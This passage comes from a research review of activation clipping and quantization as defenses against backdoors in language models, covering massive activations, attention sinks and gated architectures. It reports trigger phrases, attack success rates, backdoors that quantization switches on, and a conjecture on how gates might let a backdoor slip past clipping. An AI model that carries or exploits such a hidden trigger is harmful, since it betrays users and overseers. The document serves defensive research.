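Separate limits for each language would help with ordinary prompts but are awkward for this backdoor. The prompt is in English and the answer in French, so the defender would have to decide which limits apply when the language switches.

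### Quantization as an accidental defense

Some quantization methods clip activations, so they might sometimes remove a backdoor by accident. Several studies have used quantization as a baseline defense for language models.

Min and colleagues applied 4-bit quantization to three models, each with five kinds of trigger for two behaviors. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent.

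| Model | Behavior | No defense | 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment steering | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | Sentiment steering | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment steering | 53.3 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3 | 83.3 |

(The paper prints 92.09 for undefended refusal in Llama-2-7B, but its five results average 84.1.)

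Quantization more than halved attack success in the smaller Llama model but barely changed it in Mistral. Results for single triggers were even less consistent. Quantization reduced refusals triggered by "Discussing OpenAI" from 90.89% to zero in Llama-2-13B, but raised refusals triggered by "Current year: 2024" from 58.28% to 94.18% in Mistral.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports a similar spread for backdoors that make models answer harmful requests. Quantization lowered the average success rate across four attacks from 82.36% to 70.66% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from about 81% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each backdoor in the Llama-3.1 model still worked at least 46% of the time.

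These results provide little evidence about clipping activations. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that includes the same kind of baseline, describes it as working through low-precision weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) likewise rounds each model parameter to 4 bits. Rounding the weights can disturb a backdoor that depends on small changes to them, but it puts no limit on the activations. A proper test would keep the weights at full precision, clip only the activations, and measure both attack success and perplexity.

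Evidence from image classifiers is also discouraging. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that backdoors still succeeded more than 90% of the time after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization. On CIFAR-10, 4-bit quantization severely reduced the networks' normal accuracy but left the backdoor working. Quantization also interfered with detection. Only one of five defenses found the backdoors at full precision, and none found them in the 8-bit networks.

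Attackers can design a backdoor that quantization switches on. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) includes a test on StarCoder-1B, a code-writing model. At full precision, 49% of the attacked model's code was secure. Under LLM.int8(), only 2.7% was secure, while the model's score on an ordinary programming benchmark rose slightly, from 11.1 to 13.7. LLM.int8() doesn't clip large activations, so clipping can't explain the change.

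## Models trained without large outliers

Large outliers are common in language models but not inevitable. Researchers have trained models whose largest activations are a small fraction of the usual size, and these models predict text as well as standard ones. Some developers now release models built this way. Clipping should damage these models less, although that alone doesn't make a trigger easier to catch.

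### Letting an attention head do nothing

Most of these designs give an attention head another way to have little effect when nothing in the text is relevant. The head no longer needs a spike token to produce a nearly constant output, so training is less likely to create the spike.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in GPT-2 by giving every head an extra key k′ and value v′, both learned and independent of the text. A head could then attend to k′ instead of the first token, and v′ supplied the constant. The model had no massive activations and predicted text about as well as the original.

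Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort changed the softmax instead, in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head can only approach zero by making the gaps between its scores ever larger, and outliers help to produce those gaps. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1), with γ ≤ 0 and ζ ≥ 1

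With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, an attention weight of 0.02 becomes about −0.009, which the clip raises to zero. A moderate gap in scores is therefore enough to make a weight exactly zero.

The same paper proposed a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. An and colleagues arrived at a similar remedy in 2025. They concluded that outliers help attention scale its output according to the context, and that a model with an explicit context-aware scaling factor doesn't need them.

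Nrusimha and colleagues (2024) instead made outliers costly. Their activation regularization adds a penalty on kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

kurtosis = mean[(a − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution and about 4,000 for a list of 4,096 numbers with only one nonzero entry. Penalizing kurtosis discourages outliers but does not provide attention heads with a substitute for them.

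### Ablations on 7-billion-parameter models

The March 2026 paper by Sun, Canziani and colleagues compares several designs by training each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The threshold for a sink is again 30% of a head's attention.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
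| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block:

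h_next = h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

In a model with 4,096 channels, a block can then add at most 64 times the learned scale to any channel. A single early block can no longer add a value in the thousands. If the scale were 1, at least nine blocks would have to change the same channel in the same direction to reach 520.

The query-key variant normalizes the queries and keys instead of the whole input to the attention block. The researchers take the much lower peak of 92 as a sign that models produce spikes mainly to influence queries and keys.

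DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with γ · tanh(αx) + β, applied to each channel separately. With α = 0.5, and ignoring γ and β, an entry of 0.2 becomes about 0.1 regardless of the other channels. RMSNorm would shrink the same entry to 0.004 in a vector with LLaMA2-7B's spikes. A spike in a DynamicTanh model therefore can't push the other entries close to zero, so it would do little to reduce the training loss.

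Attention sinks persist under all three normalization changes, so the models must form them without relying on large outliers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a similar result with force-sink masking, which produced stronger sinks than the baseline but hidden states with much smaller norms.

Gating removes most of the sinks as well as the spikes, but only if the gate responds to the current hidden state. With a fixed gate, 41.3% of heads still had a sink, and the largest activation was 1,884. Gates that depended only on a token's position or its original embedding did little better.

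Other changes reduced the spikes but raised perplexity. Replacing each feed-forward block with a single linear layer reduced the largest activation to 688, with a perplexity of 12.5. Using attention heads with only 8 channels gave a largest activation of 291 and a perplexity of 11.3.

Computing the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 had the opposite effect. It raised the largest activation to 38,470 while the share of heads with sinks fell to 13.0%. Perplexity stayed at 10.1, so two models can predict text equally well even when one has activations hundreds of times larger than the other's.

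These models were trained on much less text than the original Llama models, and their exact peaks may not hold with longer training. Doubling the training data halved the standard model's peak. Chen and colleagues found that Ling-mini's peak instead grew from 7,648 to 10,240 as training went from 5 to 20 trillion tokens. Such variation is too small to explain the drop from 3,818 to around 100 or 200, but the figure of 520 is less certain.

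### The gate has to be able to close

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gating in more detail. Their best version multiplies the output Y of each head, channel by channel:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the normalized hidden state of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which returns a number between 0 and 1. If a gate value is 0.05, the head passes on 5% of its output in that channel, whichever tokens it attended to.

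The team trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. "Average peak" in the table is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers, so the peak in a single layer can be higher.

| Gate | Average peak | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
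| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the output, same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The gate in the last row has the same form as the best one, but its value can't fall below 0.5, so it can never fully shut off a head's output. With this gate, most of the massive activations and nearly all of the attention sink came back. The best gate's average value was only 0.116.

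*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* adds that a nearly closed gate also weakens the gradients that collect at the first token during training, even if the attention weights stay the same. Those gradients are thought to contribute to the growth of massive activations.

The effect of gating may depend on scale. In models of about one million parameters, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* could not reproduce the published effect. This is weak evidence against the published results, which came from models thousands of times larger.

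### Why a trained model still needs its spikes

These results are compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B after researchers zeroed a handful of its activations. LLaMA2-7B had learned weights that depend on a spike, and zeroing removed the spike without changing those weights. A model trained with a gate learns weights that work with the gate, so it does not need spikes.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares limiting a model's gate during training with limiting it afterwards. SwiGLU, the usual feed-forward design in Llama-type models, has a gate with no upper limit. The researchers trained small models of 9 million and 30 million parameters, some with SwiGLU and some with MemGLU, a replacement whose gate has one. The two kinds reached similar losses. But when the researchers limited the gate of a SwiGLU model after training, its loss rose every time, whether they removed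 the large values, capped them or shrank them smoothly.

Limiting activations during training is not always enough, however. The Qwen team's models could train under a tight limit on the residual stream only if they also had gated attention, apparently because a model needs another way to do what the spikes do. MemGLU is less restrictive because it limits a value inside the feed-forward block, not the residual stream.

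The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out that adding gates to a pretrained model doesn't work without retraining, because the other weights were trained without them.

### Gates, sink terms and clamps in released models

Alibaba's Qwen models are the clearest case of adoption. Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3-Next with output gates, which it said help eliminate attention sinks and massive activations. Of the model's 48 layers, 12 use gated softmax attention and 36 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention (Raschka, *gated attention*). According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Qwen kept this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

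Developers have reasons unrelated to backdoors for training models without large outliers. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, gating slowed the model by less than 2%, improved benchmark scores and nearly eliminated sudden jumps in training loss.

The measured activations are much smaller than in the previous generation.

| Model | Attention design | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 17,664 |
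| Qwen3-32B | Standard | 35,328 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated, mostly linear | 122 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gated, mostly linear | 956 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gated, mostly linear | about 1,850 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gated, mostly linear | 132 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Learned sink term | 43,008 |

All the figures come from Chen and colleagues. They list 167 for Qwen3.5-27B at one representative layer, but they also report that its overall peak is 14 times that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which gives about 1,850.

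Gating may not be the only reason for Qwen3.5's lower peaks. Qwen3.5 also replaced most of its softmax attention, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Mixture-of-experts models have lower peaks in the older generation too. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no output gates, peaks at only 1,512.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* found that Qwen3.5 models, which use a newer hybrid architecture, still have small activation peaks just before their softmax attention layers. In six hybrid models with the same kind of linear attention, deleting the four largest values at the input to each softmax attention layer cut average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6%.

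OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink term. Each head has an extra score s that competes with the scores z of the real tokens:

weight of token i = e^(z_i) / (e^s + Σ_j e^(z_j))

If s is 1, the sink term would take 80% of the weight, as the spike token did in the earlier example, but it adds nothing to the output. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) measured the sink term's share at 34% to 48% in gpt-oss-20b.

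Yet gpt-oss-20b has a larger peak than any of the Qwen models in the table. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) suggests that the model may still use spikes to supply a constant output. Its sink term can absorb attention but has no value vector, so it can't supply that output as v′ did in GPT-2. This explanation is incomplete, because an output gate doesn't supply a constant either and still removes most of the spikes.

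Other developers clamp activations inside the feed-forward block. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a SwiGLU block that keeps one of its two factors between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10. The developers found that this eliminated outliers and stabilized training without lowering performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports clipping activations in a few expert networks whose outputs had grown out of control. The side effects were negligible because normal activations rarely reached the threshold.

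A clamp at this point doesn't bound the residual stream. If both factors are limited to 10, each product can still reach about 100, and the down matrix adds up thousands of weighted products, so a value in the thousands remains possible.

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines gated attention with Attention Residuals, which let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum. The evidence on how Attention Residuals affect outliers is contradictory. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) found no significant massive activations in a model with Attention Residuals, while *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found stronger sinks and larger outliers than in a standard model. The Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or peaks, so it doesn't show which finding holds for that model.

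Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an August 2026 preview of the Qwen4 design, splits the residual stream into four branches and uses gates to control what each block reads from them. A defender would have to decide whether to clip the branches or the mixture each block receives.

### Clipping a model with small outliers

A defender usually can't choose the architecture, and a fine-tuned model mostly inherits its base model's outliers. Chen and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning. The peak activation stayed at 7,968 in the smallest model, rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the middle one, and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the largest. The drop came from the late layers, while the high values in the middle layers changed by no more than about 0.5%.

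*S2D* describes a method for shrinking outliers in an existing model without retraining it from scratch. A defender could apply such a method before clipping. But the method changes the weights, so a test would have to separate the method's effect on the backdoor from the effect of clipping.

Smaller outliers do reduce the side effects of a tight bound. Suppose a hidden state has one outlier of 92, as in the query-key variant, and 4,095 ordinary values of 0.3. Clipping the outlier to 50 makes the ordinary entries in the next block's input about 1.75 times larger, compared with 40 times larger under the same bound in the earlier example based on LLaMA2-7B.

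Per-channel bounds are also tighter. If the outlier of 92 occurs once in every 2,048 tokens, the three-sigma rule sets that channel's upper bound at about 6, compared with 171 for a spike of 2,557. A trigger can therefore raise the channel much less at ordinary tokens before clipping takes effect, although the rule still clips the natural outlier.

Chen and colleagues' quantization test gives some direct support. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile caused an error nearly as large as the signal in most models with larger peaks, but an error of only about 0.2% of the signal's energy in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The error was noticeably larger in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B than in the 0.8B model, despite their low peaks.

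Training a model without large outliers does not make a trigger's effect larger. A shift of half a standard deviation in every channel stays within per-channel bounds whether or not the model has spikes elsewhere. Gates might even give a backdoor a new way to avoid clipping. If a trigger raised a gate from 0.05 to 0.9, the head's output would grow 18-fold, but the gate value would still lie between 0 and 1, and the output might be no larger than when ordinary text opens the same gate. This is a conjecture, and it would fail if the gate never opened on ordinary text, because a defender could then bound the gate's value.

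If a model learns a backdoor while a limit is active, the backdoor works within that limit. DeepSeek-V4's limits of 10, or the Qwen team's limit on the residual stream, would therefore not remove a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. To affect it, a defender would have to set a tighter limit than the one used in training.

No published work appears to have tested a clipping defense against backdoors on a model that generates text, whether low-outlier or standard. Qiu and colleagues released models and code that would suit such a test. Researchers could plant the same language-switching backdoor in a gated model and an ungated one, clip both at a range of bounds, and compare how far attack success falls before perplexity rises and ordinary French gets worse.
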